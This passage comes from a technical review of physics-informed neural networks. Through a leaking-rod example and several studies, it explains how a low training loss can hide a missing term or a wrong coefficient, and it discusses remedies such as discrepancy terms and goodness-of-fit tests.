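If the engineer omits the term −k u, the encoded equation becomes the ordinary heat equation, in which the hump decays at only 0.099 per hour. A perfectly trained PINN predicts a peak of e^(−0.197), or 0.821, which is 2.7 times too high. As with the wrong diffusivity earlier, the loss is zero and the output looks plausible. Substituting this output into the full equation would give a residual of k u, or about 0.41 at the peak, but that calculation requires the omitted term.

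### How a fitted coefficient hides the leak

Thermometers on the rod would show at once that 0.821 is wrong. The engineer might then suspect the diffusivity and solve an inverse problem for D. The readings show a hump decaying at 0.599 per hour, and D is the only coefficient that can produce this:

D_fit × π² = Dπ² + k

D_fit = 0.01 + 0.5/π² = 0.0607

The fitted diffusivity is six times too large, but for this starting temperature, the heat equation with D = 0.0607 has the same solution as the true equation with its leak. The network can therefore match every measurement, including any that the engineer held back to test it, and every term of the loss can reach zero. More thermometers or a longer experiment would not help, because the two solutions are equal at every position and time.

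The engineer can learn only the decay rate from the hump, and both diffusion and the leak contribute to it. Separating them takes a test in which they contribute in different proportions. Diffusion makes the pattern sin(nπx) decay at a rate of n²π²D, so it acts faster on finer patterns, while the leak removes heat at the rate k whatever the pattern. If the rod starts from sin(2πx), a hump next to a dip, the true decay rate is 4 × 0.099 + 0.5 = 0.895 per hour, and the true peak after two hours is 0.167. The fitted model has a decay rate of 4 × 0.599 = 2.395 per hour, so it predicts a peak of 0.0083, about a twentieth of the true value.

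The table adds a third test, on a rod of the same metal that is twice as long and starts with one broad hump.

| Peak after two hours | Truth | Leak omitted, D = 0.01 | Leak omitted, D fitted as 0.0607 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hump, sin(πx) | 0.302 | 0.821 | 0.302 |
| Hump and dip, sin(2πx) | 0.167 | 0.454 | 0.0083 |
| One hump on a two-metre rod | 0.350 | 0.952 | 0.741 |

Without fitting, the prediction is 2.7 times too high in every test, since the missing factor is always e^(−kt). Fitting removes the error from the first test but makes it unpredictable in the others. The fitted model is far too low on the finer pattern and about two times too high on the longer rod, so no fixed safety margin would cover the error.

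An engineer who looked up the metal's diffusivity would be suspicious of a fitted value six times too large. But with a slower leak (k = 0.02), the fitted value would be only 20% too large, which the engineer might attribute to differences between samples of the metal.

Fock (2026), in *Wrong Operator or Blind Design?*, ran a very similar experiment. The diffusivity was again 0.01, the missing term had a coefficient of 0.18, and the starting temperature combined three sine patterns with one, three and five half-waves. Fitting the heat equation without the missing term gave a diffusivity of 0.0189. No single value could match the data exactly, because compensating for the leak would take a diffusivity of 0.028 for the broadest pattern but only 0.011 for the finest. The fitted value therefore depended on when the measurements were taken. When each quarter of the experiment was fitted separately,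 the value rose from 0.0138 in the first to 0.0229 in the last, because the finer patterns faded and the broadest came to dominate.

Fock made these fits with an exact formula for the solution instead of a neural network, but another experiment suggests that this makes little difference. There, each of the three patterns had its own diffusion rate (0.010, 0.005 and 0.020), but the encoded equation allowed only one. The formula gave 0.0070 and a PINN gave 0.0069, both about 30% below the dominant pattern's rate. When the patterns shared one rate, the PINN was off by 0.2%.

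The prediction error barely indicated that the model was wrong. In a simple fit of the single-rate equation, the typical error was 0.027, about 4% of the typical size of the temperature field. With measurement noise of 7%, the error was about half the size of the noise, and the coefficient was still 30% off. A model with three separate rates recovered all three almost exactly, so the data contained the missing information, but the single-rate equation could not represent it.

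### When measurements expose an omission

Now suppose the engineer trusts the handbook, fixes D at 0.01 and adds the thermometer readings to the loss. The interior term favours a peak of 0.821 after two hours and the data term favours 0.302, so no output can bring both terms to zero. *On the Role of Consistency Between Physics and Data* (2026) calls the resulting lower limit on the loss a "consistency barrier".

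For the rod, the lowest possible loss is about 0.027, given dense readings over the two hours, equal weights on the two terms, and exact initial and boundary conditions. The output that achieves this loss has a peak of 0.54 after two hours, which matches neither the real rod nor the encoded equation.

So the loss can reveal missing physics if it includes measurements and no adjustable coefficient can compensate for the omission. The engineer must also recognise that a loss of 0.027 is too high. Some of the failed convection runs in the previous section had losses of about 0.013 for reasons unrelated to the equation, so a loss that stays high could equally be caused by poor training. The lowest possible loss also depends on how the terms are weighted. Giving the data term a hundredth of the weight reduces it to below 0.0007 and moves the prediction towards the wrong answer of 0.821.

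A network can also stay close to its data without solving its equation exactly, which makes a wrong equation look better than it is. Zhou, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Latent representation learning based model correction and uncertainty quantification for PDEs*, give a clear example. Their true equation was

du/dt = f(t) + λu(1 − u), with λ = 1.5

where f is a known source and the last term describes a reaction. They replaced the reaction term with λ cos(u), which has the wrong form, and let the network fit λ to 80 noise-free readings of u and f. Their network was more elaborate than a standard PINN, but its training likewise combined data with an encoded equation.

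The fitted λ was 0.237. The network's values of u were off by only 3.2%, although its reaction term was off by 42%. When a numerical solver solved the equation again from the start using the fitted reaction term and source, without readings to constrain it, the error in u rose to 10.7%. With the correct reaction term, the same procedure gave an error of 0.8%. Solving the fitted equation again is therefore a stricter test than comparing the network with its training data, though the fitted model of the leaking rod would also pass this test unless the starting temperature changed.

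### Networks trained with wrong coefficients

In *Silent Failures in Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (June 2026), David McShannon and Nicholas Dietrich tested how wrong coefficients affect the training loss. They trained PINNs without measurements on three problems. They changed the viscosity in Burgers' equation and the diffusivity in a convection-diffusion problem, in which a pulse drifts and spreads. The third problem was the lid-driven cavity, a square box of fluid with a sliding lid. Its coefficient is the Reynolds number (Re), which compares the fluid's inertia with its viscosity, and the correct values were 100 and 400.

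They raised each coefficient by 5%, 10%, 20%, 50% and 100%, and also by 200% for Burgers' equation and convection-diffusion. They trained each setting from three seeds (sets of random starting weights) for Burgers' equation and the cavity, but most of the convection-diffusion results come from a single seed. The table shows the smallest and largest changes, with averages where there were several seeds.

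| Problem | Change in coefficient | Loss, correct coefficient | Loss, wrong coefficient | Difference between the PINNs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burgers | 5% | 0.011 | 0.0006 | 0.6% |
| Burgers | 200% | 0.011 | 0.0001 | 8.0% |
| Cavity, Re = 100 | 5% | 0.0033 | 0.0127 | 24.1% |
| Cavity, Re = 100 | 100% | 0.0033 | 0.0080 | 41.5% |
| Cavity, Re = 400 | 5% | 0.0088 | 0.0089 | 32.0% |
| Cavity, Re = 400 | 100% | 0.0088 | 0.0071 | 70.6% |
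| Convection-diffusion | 5% | 0.000006 | 0.000008 | 1.9% |
| Convection-diffusion | 200% | 0.000006 | 0.000025 | 40.5% |

For the cavity at Re = 400, networks trained with double the correct Reynolds number had a lower loss than the correct model (0.0071 versus 0.0088), even though their predictions differed from its by 71%. For the cavity at Re = 100 and for convection-diffusion, the wrong coefficient raised the loss by a factor of up to about four. A user with a single run would not see this increase, and a loss of 0.000025 looks excellent on its own.

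The design of the network also affected how much the error raised the loss. With the Reynolds number 50% too high, five designs with between 8,700 and 133,000 weights gave predictions that differed from those of the correct model by 27% to 130%. The error raised the loss by 3% in the least affected design and doubled it in the most affected.

The percentages in the last column compare each network with another PINN trained with the correct coefficient, not with the true solution. This matters most for the cavity, where standard PINNs are inaccurate even with the right equation. At Re = 100, the correct PINN had errors of 4.8% in the horizontal velocity and 19.7% in the vertical velocity against a widely used benchmark simulation. The 71% difference at Re = 400 therefore reflects the training errors of both networks as well as the change in the flow. Compared with the benchmark for Re = 100,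 a network trained at Re = 150 had errors about 2 and 1.7 times those of the correct PINN, which is a real but much less dramatic deterioration.

For the other two problems, exact solutions show how large the difference should be. McShannon and Dietrich (2026) added this comparison to *Parameter misspecification in physics-informed neural networks* in October. Across the range of changes to Burgers' equation, the exact solutions differ by 0.25% to 7.3%, and the PINNs differed by 0.6% to 8.0%. For convection-diffusion, the ranges are 1.5% to 35% and 1.9% to 40%. This is the best support for the view in either paper, because it shows that the networks came close to solving the wrong equations they were given. It also shows that the harm depends on the equation, since tripling the viscosity in Burgers' equation changes the answer by about 7%, while tripling the diffusivity in convection-diffusion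 changes it by 35%.

### Seeds, scaling and longer training

The October paper also qualified the earlier results, in part by measuring the effect of the random starting weights. McShannon and Dietrich trained seven networks on Burgers' equation with the correct viscosity and seven with a viscosity 50% too high, then compared them in pairs. After 20,000 steps of Adam, a standard optimiser, the correct networks differed from one another by 6.7% on average, while the wrong networks differed from the correct ones by only 5.4%. Anyone who compared one network of each kind at this stage could easily have mistaken variation from the starting weights for an effect of the viscosity.

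Further training with L-BFGS reduced the two figures to 1.8% and 2.7%. The effect of the wrong viscosity was now larger on average, but the two sets of differences still overlapped. The June paper describes training with Adam followed by L-BFGS, but the October paper lists the same results at the checkpoint before L-BFGS, so it is unclear which stage the June results belong to.

In the cavity, the effect of a 50% change was clearly larger than the variation between seeds. Correct networks differed from one another by 18% on average and 28% at most, while wrong networks differed from correct ones by at least 91%. Smaller changes are harder to interpret, because the June differences of 24% and 32% for a 5% change are close to what a new seed alone can produce.

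A series of single runs around Re = 100 also suggests that variation between training runs is a more likely cause of the difference than the coefficient. The difference from the correct network was 13% at Re = 50, 27% at Re = 75 and 62.5% at Re = 90. If the coefficient were responsible, the difference should shrink as the Reynolds number approaches its correct value, but it grew. The June paper attributes a similar asymmetry to networks fitting smoother flows more easily. That may explain the low losses, but not why a flow closer to the correct one should look more different from it.

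Raw losses are also not comparable between equations with different coefficients. If a half-trained network for the rod has a small ripple in its output, 0.001 sin(10πx), the ripple's curvature reaches 0.99, and the equation multiplies this by D. The ripple adds as much as 0.0099 to the residual when D = 0.01, and half as much when D = 0.005. Because the loss squares the residual, halving D cuts the ripple's contribution to the loss to a quarter. A smaller coefficient can therefore lower the loss without improving the solution.

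In the cavity, raising the Reynolds number reduces the coefficient on the viscous term in this way. McShannon and Dietrich tracked three correct networks at Re = 400 and three wrong ones at Re = 600 over a longer training run.

| Stage of training | Average loss, correct (Re = 400) | Average loss, wrong (Re = 600) |
|---|---|---|
| 25,000 Adam steps | 0.0075 | 0.0063 |
| 50,000 Adam steps | 0.0059 | 0.0052 |
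| 100,000 Adam steps | 0.0066 | 0.0040 |
| After L-BFGS | 0.00025 | 0.00058 |

The wrong networks had the lower average loss until the last stage, when the order reversed. The paper attributes their early advantage to scaling, but scaling can directly account for only part of it. At 25,000 steps, the boundary terms made up more than four fifths of the loss. These terms do not contain the Reynolds number, yet they were also lower for the wrong networks. Perhaps the optimiser could reduce them further because the equation made up less of the total.

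These results undermine the most surprising claim from June, that a wrong coefficient can give a better score than the right one. That did happen in partly trained networks, but their scores are weak evidence of how well either network solved its equation. The broader claim, that the training loss cannot reveal physics that was left out, still holds. After L-BFGS, the wrong networks had a loss of 0.00058, about a fifteenth of the 0.0088 that the correct networks had in the June experiments. A user who accepted any loss below 0.001 would have approved the wrong networks. The user also cannot rely on a wrong network ending with the higher loss, since McShannon and Dietrich attribute that result to the flow at Re = 600 being harder to learn. Both papers also test ways of recovering the encoded coefficient from a trained network, but these require more than the reported loss.

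### Experiments that remove or replace terms

The June and October experiments change coefficients but keep every term, so they do not directly test the effect of leaving one out. A user who suspects a wrong coefficient can try other values until one fits, but if a term is missing, no value of the existing coefficients gives the true equation. There is less evidence on missing terms, and much of it comes from networks that were also trained on measurements.

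In *Physics-guided correction for operator learning under model misspecification*, Ma, Boullé and colleagues (2026) deleted whole terms from Burgers' equation. In separate runs, they removed the advection term, which describes how the fluid carries its own velocity along, and the diffusion term, which smooths out steep gradients. They trained DeepONets, a type of neural operator, on solution data and a penalty on the residual. Each network learned from 2,000 examples to predict the flow from its starting state, and they tested it on another 100.

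| Physics in the training of the network | Average error on test problems |
|---|---|
| Full equation | 0.8% |
| No physics, data only | 2.1% |
| Diffusion term missing | 6.6% |
| Advection term missing | 8.0% |
| Extra cubic term added | 14.2% |

In these tests, using an incomplete equation made the predictions about three to four times worse than using no equation. Ma and colleagues explain that the wrong residual biases training towards solutions of the wrong equation and can conflict with the data.

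They found a much larger effect in a reaction-diffusion problem, where they replaced the reaction term −k_r u with −k_r, so that the reaction no longer depended directly on the concentration u. The error rose from 0.09% to 161%, while a network trained only on data had an error of 0.36%. Predicting zero everywhere would have given an error of 100%. This example shows that wrong physics can make predictions much worse, but the failure would not be silent, because anyone who compared the predictions with the data would notice it.

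The reverse can also happen, where a network predicts the field accurately but infers a meaningless coefficient. *A Physics-Informed Neural Network Approach to Multiphysics Continuum Modeling of Cancer Growth* (2026) describes a network that infers the permeability of tissue, or how easily fluid passes through it. One of the equations in its loss is Darcy's law, under which fluid flows through a porous material at a speed proportional to the pressure gradient and the permeability. Removing this law barely changed the error in the predicted fields, from 0.0017 to 0.0018, but raised the error in the permeability from less than 5% to more than 100%. Without Darcy's law, very little in the training tied the permeability to the fields, so an accurate field was no evidence that the permeability was right.

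A larger comparison also suggests that encoding the wrong physics is riskier than encoding too little. In *The Encoding-Learning Tradeoff in Scientific Machine Learning*, Vejandla, Joshi and colleagues tested 270 models of the Brusselator, a simplified chemical system whose concentrations can oscillate. Incorrect physics multiplied the forecast error by up to 6,400, while learning the same term from data multiplied it by only 1.7. How much this worst case matters in practice depends on the correct model's error. If that error were 0.001%, for example, multiplying it by 6,400 would give 6.4%.

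## The view that this is ordinary model error with known remedies

Physicists and statisticians can accept that a training loss does not reveal missing physics without seeing this as a new kind of problem. Every physical model omits something, and an omission in a PINN's equations would cause the same trouble in any other model that used them. The familiar remedy is to compare predictions with measurements, look for the cause of any disagreement, and then correct the equation or allow for its error. On this view, a neural network can make that work harder or easier, but the work is the same.

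Weather forecasting provides a long precedent. Wikle, North and colleagues (2025), in *A Statistician's Overview of Mechanistic-Informed Modeling*, trace the PINN's mix of data and equations back to Sasaki, who in 1958 proposed estimating the state of the atmosphere by minimising the mismatch with observations while requiring the forecast equations to hold. At first the estimate had to follow the equations exactly. Later versions allowed for errors in them:

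next state = model's prediction from the current state + η

Here η is the model's error, and its assumed size determines how far the estimate can depart from the equations to fit the observations. A PINN trained on equations and data makes the same kind of compromise, controlled by the multiplier on its interior term. A large multiplier penalizes departures from the equation heavily, as a small assumed error does. Forecasters set the size of η to reflect how wrong they think the model is, while PINN users often choose the multiplier simply because it helps training.

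### What counts as a wrong model

*Unknown Unknowns* (Cruz-Martinez, Cuesta-Lazaro and colleagues, 2026) sets out this view in detail. The review appeared in August in a PHYSTAT series on checking machine learning in particle physics, astrophysics and cosmology. It defines a model as misspecified if no setting of its parameters reproduces the real process behind the data, including that process's hidden variables and causes. By this definition, the leaking rod's heat equation is misspecified even when a fitted diffusivity makes it match every thermometer reading.

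*Euler operators for mis-specified physics-informed neural networks* uses a narrower definition, under which a problem is misspecified if no solution satisfies both the equation and the data. By that definition, the fitted rod is well specified. Cruz-Martinez and colleagues acknowledge that measurements can test only this narrower condition. Their tests show whether a model reproduces the data, but a model can do that through the wrong mechanism.

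When a model fails to reproduce the data, the equation may be wrong, but the review also lists numerical approximations, wrong assumptions about the noise, and poorly understood instruments as possible causes. In 1998, two teams of astronomers set out to measure how fast the expansion of the universe was slowing down and found that it was speeding up, because their model lacked a term. In 2011, the OPERA experiment appeared to find neutrinos travelling faster than light, but the cause was faulty timing equipment. In both cases theory and data disagreed, and only further checks could show whether the model or the measurement was wrong.

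According to the review, machine learning increases both the risk of misspecification and the chance of detecting it. A learned model can pick up correlations that aren't causal and then fail outside its training conditions. The data are also so complex that people struggle to see what went wrong. However, a classifier that learns to tell real data from simulated data can find differences that no one would notice in a plot. The review mostly concerns networks trained on simulations, but its point about inherited errors also applies to PINNs, because they inherit the omissions in their equations.

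### How measurements reveal a wrong equation

The simplest check is a goodness-of-fit test, which compares the mismatch between predictions and measurements with the known size of the measurement noise. One divides each mismatch by the standard deviation of the noise, squares the result, and averages the squares over all the measurements. If the equation is right, the average should be close to 1.

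This can detect errors that are smaller than the noise. In one of Fock's experiments, the wrong equation caused an error about half the size of the noise, which would raise the average to about 1.25. Chance makes the average vary by about √(2/N) for N independent readings. With 50 readings that is 0.2, so the excess could easily be luck, but with 1,000 it is 0.045 and the excess is clear. The engineer needs to know the size of the noise from another source, such as repeated readings. Someone who overestimated it by 12% would get an average of about 1 and see nothing wrong.

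As a second kind of test, Cruz-Martinez and colleagues recommend fitting a model in one physical regime and testing it in another. Random splitting, the standard in machine learning, only checks whether a model can predict data like the data it was fitted to. Cosmologists test across regimes when they fit a model to radiation from the early universe and use it to predict today's expansion rate. The prediction disagrees with direct measurements, and they still don't know whether the cause is new physics or a measurement error. For the leaking rod, random held-out readings would not have shown that the fitted diffusivity was wrong, but readings from a finer starting pattern would.

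Closure tests check whether a method can recover a known law from artificial data generated with that law. Raissi and colleagues' flow past a cylinder was one such test. Passing such a test does not show that the equation has the right form for a real system. The review also suggests generating data from deliberately altered laws to see how much a law can change before the model visibly misfits the data. A PINN user could do this before running any experiment to learn which omissions from the equation the planned measurements could reveal.

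No combination of these tests can confirm that a model is right. Cruz-Martinez and colleagues therefore describe a loop in which people test the model, trace the fault, change the model and test again. They recommend hiding the final result until the model is settled, so that people don't stop looking for faults once they like the answer. But the loop requires measurements, so someone who trains a PINN on equations alone cannot complete it.

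### When the data and the equation disagree

The consistency barrier in the leaking rod example also arises when the equation is exact and the data are wrong. *On the Role of Consistency Between Physics and Data* (Becerra-Zuniga and colleagues, February 2026) measures the resulting loss of accuracy, using a steady version of Burgers' equation with a viscosity of 0.01. The researchers chose a smooth, wavy solution and then added the source term that makes it satisfy the equation, so they knew the right answer everywhere.

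The training readings came from conventional simulations on coarse, medium and fine grids, and from the exact solution. Each network had four readings inside the domain, one exact boundary value, and 1,000 collocation points. The errors below are root-mean-square differences from the exact solution, for a velocity of several units.

| Source of the readings | Error of the simulation | Error of the PINN |
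|---|---|---|
| Coarse grid (81 points) | 0.28 | 0.097 |
| Medium grid (641 points) | 0.0019 | 0.0010 |
| Fine grid (7,121 points) | 0.0000035 | 0.0000053 |
| Exact solution | 0 | 0.0000066 |

With the coarse data, the exact equation helped remove about two thirds of the error, but the network's error was still almost 15,000 times larger than with exact readings. The coarse readings have a mean squared error of 0.084, so even the exact solution has a data term of that size, and the optimiser can lower the total loss by moving towards the wrong readings. With the fine grid, this effect is negligible, and the remaining error comes from the network itself.

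Becerra-Zuniga and colleagues also varied the relative weight of the equation and the data. The data term could fall to about 10⁻¹¹ with the fine-grid readings, but with the coarse readings it stalled at around 0.001 however much weight they gave it, and the residual rose sharply. Any user with measurements can vary the weights too, and if no weighting makes both terms small, and poor training is not the cause, the equation and the data conflict.

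This test doesn't show which of them is wrong. Relying more on the equation improved the prediction here because the equation was exact by design, but it made the prediction worse for the leaking rod, where the equation lacked a term.

An earlier study, *Recipes for when physics fails* (Bajaj, McLennan and colleagues, 2023), shows what can happen when training makes no allowance for errors in the data. It added random errors to the starting values of two problems. For the Schrödinger equation, which describes a wave, the errors had a standard deviation of 0.1, while the true profile peaks at 2. For Burgers' equation, the standard deviation was 0.5, half the height of the true profile. The networks fitted the 50 faulty starting values closely, and the equation then carried the errors forward in time. Each result was close to a valid solution of the right equation for the wrong starting values.

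Bajaj and colleagues tried adding more physics by penalising violations of a conservation law that the true wave obeys. The network then conserved the quantity better, but its prediction was no more accurate. They concluded that such penalties push training towards a local minimum that obeys the physics but keeps the errors from the starting data. This is possible because a wave that starts in the wrong shape can obey the same conservation law.

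A standard statistical tool, the Gaussian process, did help. It fits a curve under an assumption about how quickly the true values can vary. They smoothed the starting values with it before training the network on them, and the network's error was then almost as low as with perfect data. They used held-out readings to choose how smooth the curve should be. One setting matched the training values almost perfectly but had a mean squared error of 0.047 on the held-out readings. A smoother setting had an error of 0.011, close to the best possible because the noise alone contributes 0.01.

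This is good evidence that old remedies still work, at least for random errors. Smoothing works because errors at neighbouring points are unrelated and tend to cancel. It would not correct an instrument that reads high everywhere or supply a term missing from the equation.

### Adding a discrepancy term

The standard remedy for a wrong equation is a discrepancy term, an added function, fitted to data, that stands for what the encoded equations get wrong. Wang (2026), in *Where Is My Physics Wrong?*, traces the idea to Kennedy and O'Hagan's work of 2001 on calibrating computer models. In its basic form, it is

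measurement = model(x, θ) + δ(x) + noise

where x stands for the conditions of the experiment, θ for the model's unknown coefficients, and δ for the discrepancy. Kennedy and O'Hagan treated δ as an unknown smooth function, and used the data to estimate it together with θ.

Suppose a spring hangs from the arm of a stand, and a ruler on the bench shows how far its lower end drops under different loads. The model is drop = θ × load. The arm also bends, so the drop is larger than the stretch of the spring. θ has to account for the bending unless the model includes the discrepancy term δ, which can account for it instead.

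In this form, the correction applies to the model's output. Zou, Meng and Karniadakis (2023), in *Correcting model misspecification in physics-informed neural networks (PINNs)*, put it inside the equation instead. If the assumed equation is N₀(u) = f, where N₀ stands for the operations it applies to u, the corrected equation is

N₀(u) + s = f

One network represents the solution u, and a second represents the correction s. The residual at each collocation point is now N₀(u) + s − f, and the optimiser adjusts both networks to reduce both this residual and the mismatch with the measurements. After training, s estimates the missing physics at each place and time. Zou and colleagues tested the method on several problems, including channel and cavity flows of non-Newtonian fluids, whose viscosity depends on how fast the fluid shears.

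With the correction, the equation also constrains the solution less, because setting s = f − N₀(u) makes the residual exactly zero for any u. Without measurements, the second network could therefore make any output of the first satisfy the corrected equation. Information about the missing physics comes only from the data and any limits the user places on s.

Ma and colleagues extended the idea to neural operators. Their correction depends on the predicted solution as well as the starting state, so it can apply to new starting states, whereas a correction that depends only on place and time describes a single run. In the Burgers' equation tests described earlier, networks trained on an incomplete equation did worse than a network trained on data alone, but with the correction, they did better.

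| Error in the assumed equation | Prediction error, uncorrected | Prediction error, corrected | Error in the learned correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advection term missing | 8.0% | 1.0% | 23% |
| Diffusion term missing | 6.6% | 0.95% | 19% |
| Extra cubic term | 14.2% | 0.99% | 25% |

The corrected networks were almost as accurate as the network with the full equation, and had about half the error of the network trained only on data. An incomplete equation can therefore be better than none if the network can correct it. However, the learned corrections (last column) were about a fifth to a quarter off, even though the predictions were within about 1%. Accurate predictions are therefore weak evidence that the correction describes the missing physics.

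A test on another flow shows that a correction can fit well but have the wrong form. In *Data assimilation and discrepancy modeling with shallow recurrent decoders* (2025), the model of a two-dimensional flow lacked the term 0.12ω, where ω measures the local rotation of the fluid. Selecting the formula with the smallest error gave 0.128ω plus a second term that is not in the true equation. Favouring formulas with few terms gave 0.1188ω, which is within 1% of the truth. Favouring few terms worked because the missing physics was a single term. When the missing physics is unknown, the user has to decide how strongly to favour simplicity.

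### When the correction and the coefficients trade off

The main objection to discrepancy terms is that the data may not be enough to separate the correction from the physical coefficients. *Considering discrepancy when calibrating a mechanistic electrophysiology model* (2020) states that a flexible enough correction can make the model fit whatever the values of the coefficients.

In the spring example, suppose the end drops 2.5 cm per kilogram, 2 cm from the spring and 0.5 cm from the arm. The readings fit a coefficient of 2 with a correction of 0.5 cm per kilogram, but they fit equally well a coefficient of 2.5 with no correction, or 3 with a correction of −0.5. All three versions predict the right drop for any new load on the same stand. On a rigid stand, however, the true drop is 2 cm per kilogram, and only the first version has the right coefficient. More readings on the old stand would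 not help, just as more thermometers would not have helped with the leaking rod.

The flexibility of neural networks makes this worse. *Physics-informed solution reconstruction in elasticity and heat transfer* (2025) criticises neural-network corrections for having far more adjustable parameters than measurements, which can leave both the coefficients and the reconstructed solution undetermined. It suggests that the problem often goes unnoticed because networks tend to avoid rapidly varying functions. If so, the network settles on one of many possible corrections because of this tendency, which is unrelated to the physics.

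The usual reply is to use informative priors, which encode outside knowledge about the likely values of the coefficients and the correction. For the spring, suppose the manufacturer gives the coefficient as 2.0 with a standard deviation of 0.05, and the engineer expects a correction near zero with a standard deviation of 0.3. Accurate readings fix the total at 2.5, which is 0.5 more than the manufacturer's figure. With bell-shaped priors, the most probable answer divides this 0.5 between the coefficient and the correction in proportion to the squares of their standard deviations. Nearly all of it goes to the correction, which gives a coefficient of 2.01 and a correction of 0.49.

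Now suppose the engineer is unsure of the spring (a standard deviation of 0.5) but confident in the stand (0.1). The same readings give a coefficient of 2.48 and a correction of 0.02. The fit is perfect both times, and the priors alone determine the answer. Informative priors therefore work for someone with good independent knowledge of the coefficient or of the omission. They don't help much against an omission that nobody suspects, because the natural prior is then that the correction is close to zero.

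Weaker assumptions are sometimes enough. *Bayesian Calibration of Imperfect Computer Models using Physics-Informed Priors* (2022) cites work showing that a smooth correction can make the coefficients identifiable, and that measuring several quantities that depend on the same coefficients also helps. Smoothness doesn't help with the spring, though, because the arm's bending is as smooth as the spring's stretch.

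Another approach is to compare several systems that share a coefficient. If the engineer hangs the same spring from five different stands, each stand bends differently, but the spring stretches by the same amount. *Learning Physics between Digital Twins with Low-Fidelity Models and Physics-Informed Gaussian Processes* (2022) tried this on simulated systems. When the model had no discrepancy term, the estimated range for the coefficient missed the true value in every system. With a separate discrepancy term for each system, the ranges included the true value but were very wide. Sharing information between systems narrowed the ranges, which still included the true value.

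*APIC* (2026) applies a similar idea to a substance that drifts and spreads while a reaction omitted from the model removes it. The method learns from many versions of the problem, and its error in the drift speed was about a tenth that of methods that fit each version separately. But the versions have to differ in the right way. If all five stands bent equally, the engineer would become more confident in the wrong coefficient.

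Wang's method avoids the trade-off by estimating the coefficients only from conditions where the equation holds. In the main test, a weight on a spring follows the assumed law except at displacements between 1.7 and 2.7, where an extra cubic force appears. The method divides the range of displacements into bins and makes a first fit that ignores the largest mismatches. It then flags the bins where the remaining mismatch is too large to be noise, and refits the coefficients using only the other bins. The bias in the coefficients was 0.002, compared with 0.43 for a single correction over the whole range. To confirm that the missing force is real, the method tests it on data not used to find it.

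This works well for equations that fail in a limited range of conditions, which is common in engineering. It needs enough data from conditions where the omitted process has no effect. Neither the stand nor the rod can provide such data, because the stand's arm bends under every load and the rod leaks heat at every temperature above zero.

If the data are not enough to identify a single correction, reporting several is more honest. *Bayesian Inference for Missing Physics* (2026) does this for a predator-prey model with unknown interaction terms, and produces ten plausible formulas from the same noisy measurements. Zhou and colleagues also describe such corrections as weakly identifiable, and they train the solution and the correction together so that uncertainty about one carries over to the other.

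A new measurement can do more than any of these methods. Clamping the arm of the stand, or weighing down the arm without the spring, would be enough to determine the spring's coefficient. Physicists and engineers have usually dealt with model error this way, and they can do the same with a PINN. In practice, though, much of the appeal of PINNs is that they can work where measurements are scarce, which is where the familiar remedies have the least data to use.

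## Whether a lower residual picks out the better solution

Where measurements are scarce, people often train several PINNs with different designs, loss weights or random starting weights, and keep the one with the lowest residual. This assumes that a lower residual means a smaller error, which may be false even if a small residual keeps the error small. An error bound based on the residual sets only an upper limit on each network's error, so the network with the lower residual can still have the larger error.

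A heated rod shows how this happens. Suppose the rod has ice at both ends, receives the same heating along its whole length, and has settled to a steady temperature. In suitable units,

−u″ = 1, with u(0) = u(1) = 0

where u″ is the curvature of the temperature profile. The exact solution is x(1 − x)/2, which peaks at 0.125. One network returns a temperature 2% too high everywhere. Another returns the exact solution plus a tiny ripple, 0.0001 sin(20πx).

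| Output | Mean squared residual | Largest error, as a share of the peak |
|---|---|---|
| 2% too high everywhere | 0.0004 | 2% |
| Exact, plus the ripple | 0.078 | 0.08% |

The rippled output has a residual almost 200 times larger but an error 25 times smaller. The ripple's curvature inflates the residual, as it did for the half-trained rod earlier.

Even so, the model with the lower loss is often the more accurate one. Xu and colleagues list the average loss and error of seven or eight models on each of the four equations that are standard tests of PINN failure. On every equation, the model with the lowest loss also had the smallest error. Among the 104 pairs of models with different losses on the same equation, the model with the lower loss had the lower error in 96. In seven of the eight exceptions, both networks had failed, with errors above 60%.

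These models had largely the same loss terms and the same grid of points. When the terms differ, the model with the lower loss can have the larger error. On the Allen–Cahn equation, the network that Andersen and Matsubara trained with a slope penalty had about three times the loss of Xu and colleagues' double-precision network, but an error about 160 times smaller. Andersen and Matsubara warn that the losses are not directly comparable because of the added penalty.

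### Pairs that differ in one identity

Musah (2026), in *Inverted model selection in physics-informed neural networks*, tested selection by residual on problems where the unknown quantities must satisfy an identity as well as an equation. The main example is a fluid stirred inside a disk. Its motion can be described by a streamfunction ψ, whose contours are the paths of the flow, and by the vorticity ω, the local rate of spin. The equation is

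ν∇²ω − **u**·∇ω + S = 0

The first term describes viscosity spreading the vorticity, the second describes the flow (with velocity **u**) carrying it along, and S is a ring-shaped source that drives the motion. The identity is

ω = −∇²ψ

where ∇² adds the curvatures in the two directions. It is part of the definition of vorticity, so two fields that violate it do not describe a single flow.

One version of the network returns only ψ, and the program calculates ω from it, so ω = −∇²ψ always holds. The other version returns ψ and ω separately, and its loss penalizes the mean square of ω + ∇²ψ. Musah measured both versions at fresh points.

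| Treatment of the identity | Mean squared residual of the equation | Mean squared violation of the identity |
|---|---|---|
| Penalised, weight 0.001 | 0.00601 | 3.3 |
| Built in | 0.00609 | 0 |
| Penalised, weight 1 | 0.112 | 0.0071 |

The network with the weak penalty has a slightly lower residual. But its violation is very large compared with the mean squared vorticity in a conventional reference solution, which is only about 5. The table puts the difference in residual at 1.3%, while the text gives 9.37%. Either margin is too small to support a general claim, as Musah acknowledges.

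The stronger evidence comes from two other problems: Poisson's equation in two dimensions, −∇·**q** = f with the identity **q** = ∇u, and a steady Burgers' equation in one dimension, νv′ − uv + s = 0 with the identity v = u′. For each, Musah trained 32 pairs of networks, with four network designs and eight random seeds. In each pair, one network had the identity built in and the other had a penalty with weight 0.001. Musah also trained 48 pairs on Burgers' equation with six architecture families, including two neural operators.

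A pair counted as an inversion if the penalised network had the lower residual but failed an acceptance test that the other network passed. The test's main requirement was a mean squared violation of at most one millionth.

| Test | Inversions | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Poisson | 23 of 32 | 72% |
| Burgers | 30 of 32 | 94% |
| Both | 53 of 64 | 83% |
| Six architectures, Burgers | 46 of 48 | 96% |

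Among the inverted pairs in the first study, the built-in network's residual was typically 34 times its partner's. The strict tolerance doesn't explain the results across architectures, because the penalised networks' violations there were typically between about 0.8 and 9. In the nine pairs for Poisson's equation that did not invert, the penalised network happened to satisfy the identity closely enough to pass.

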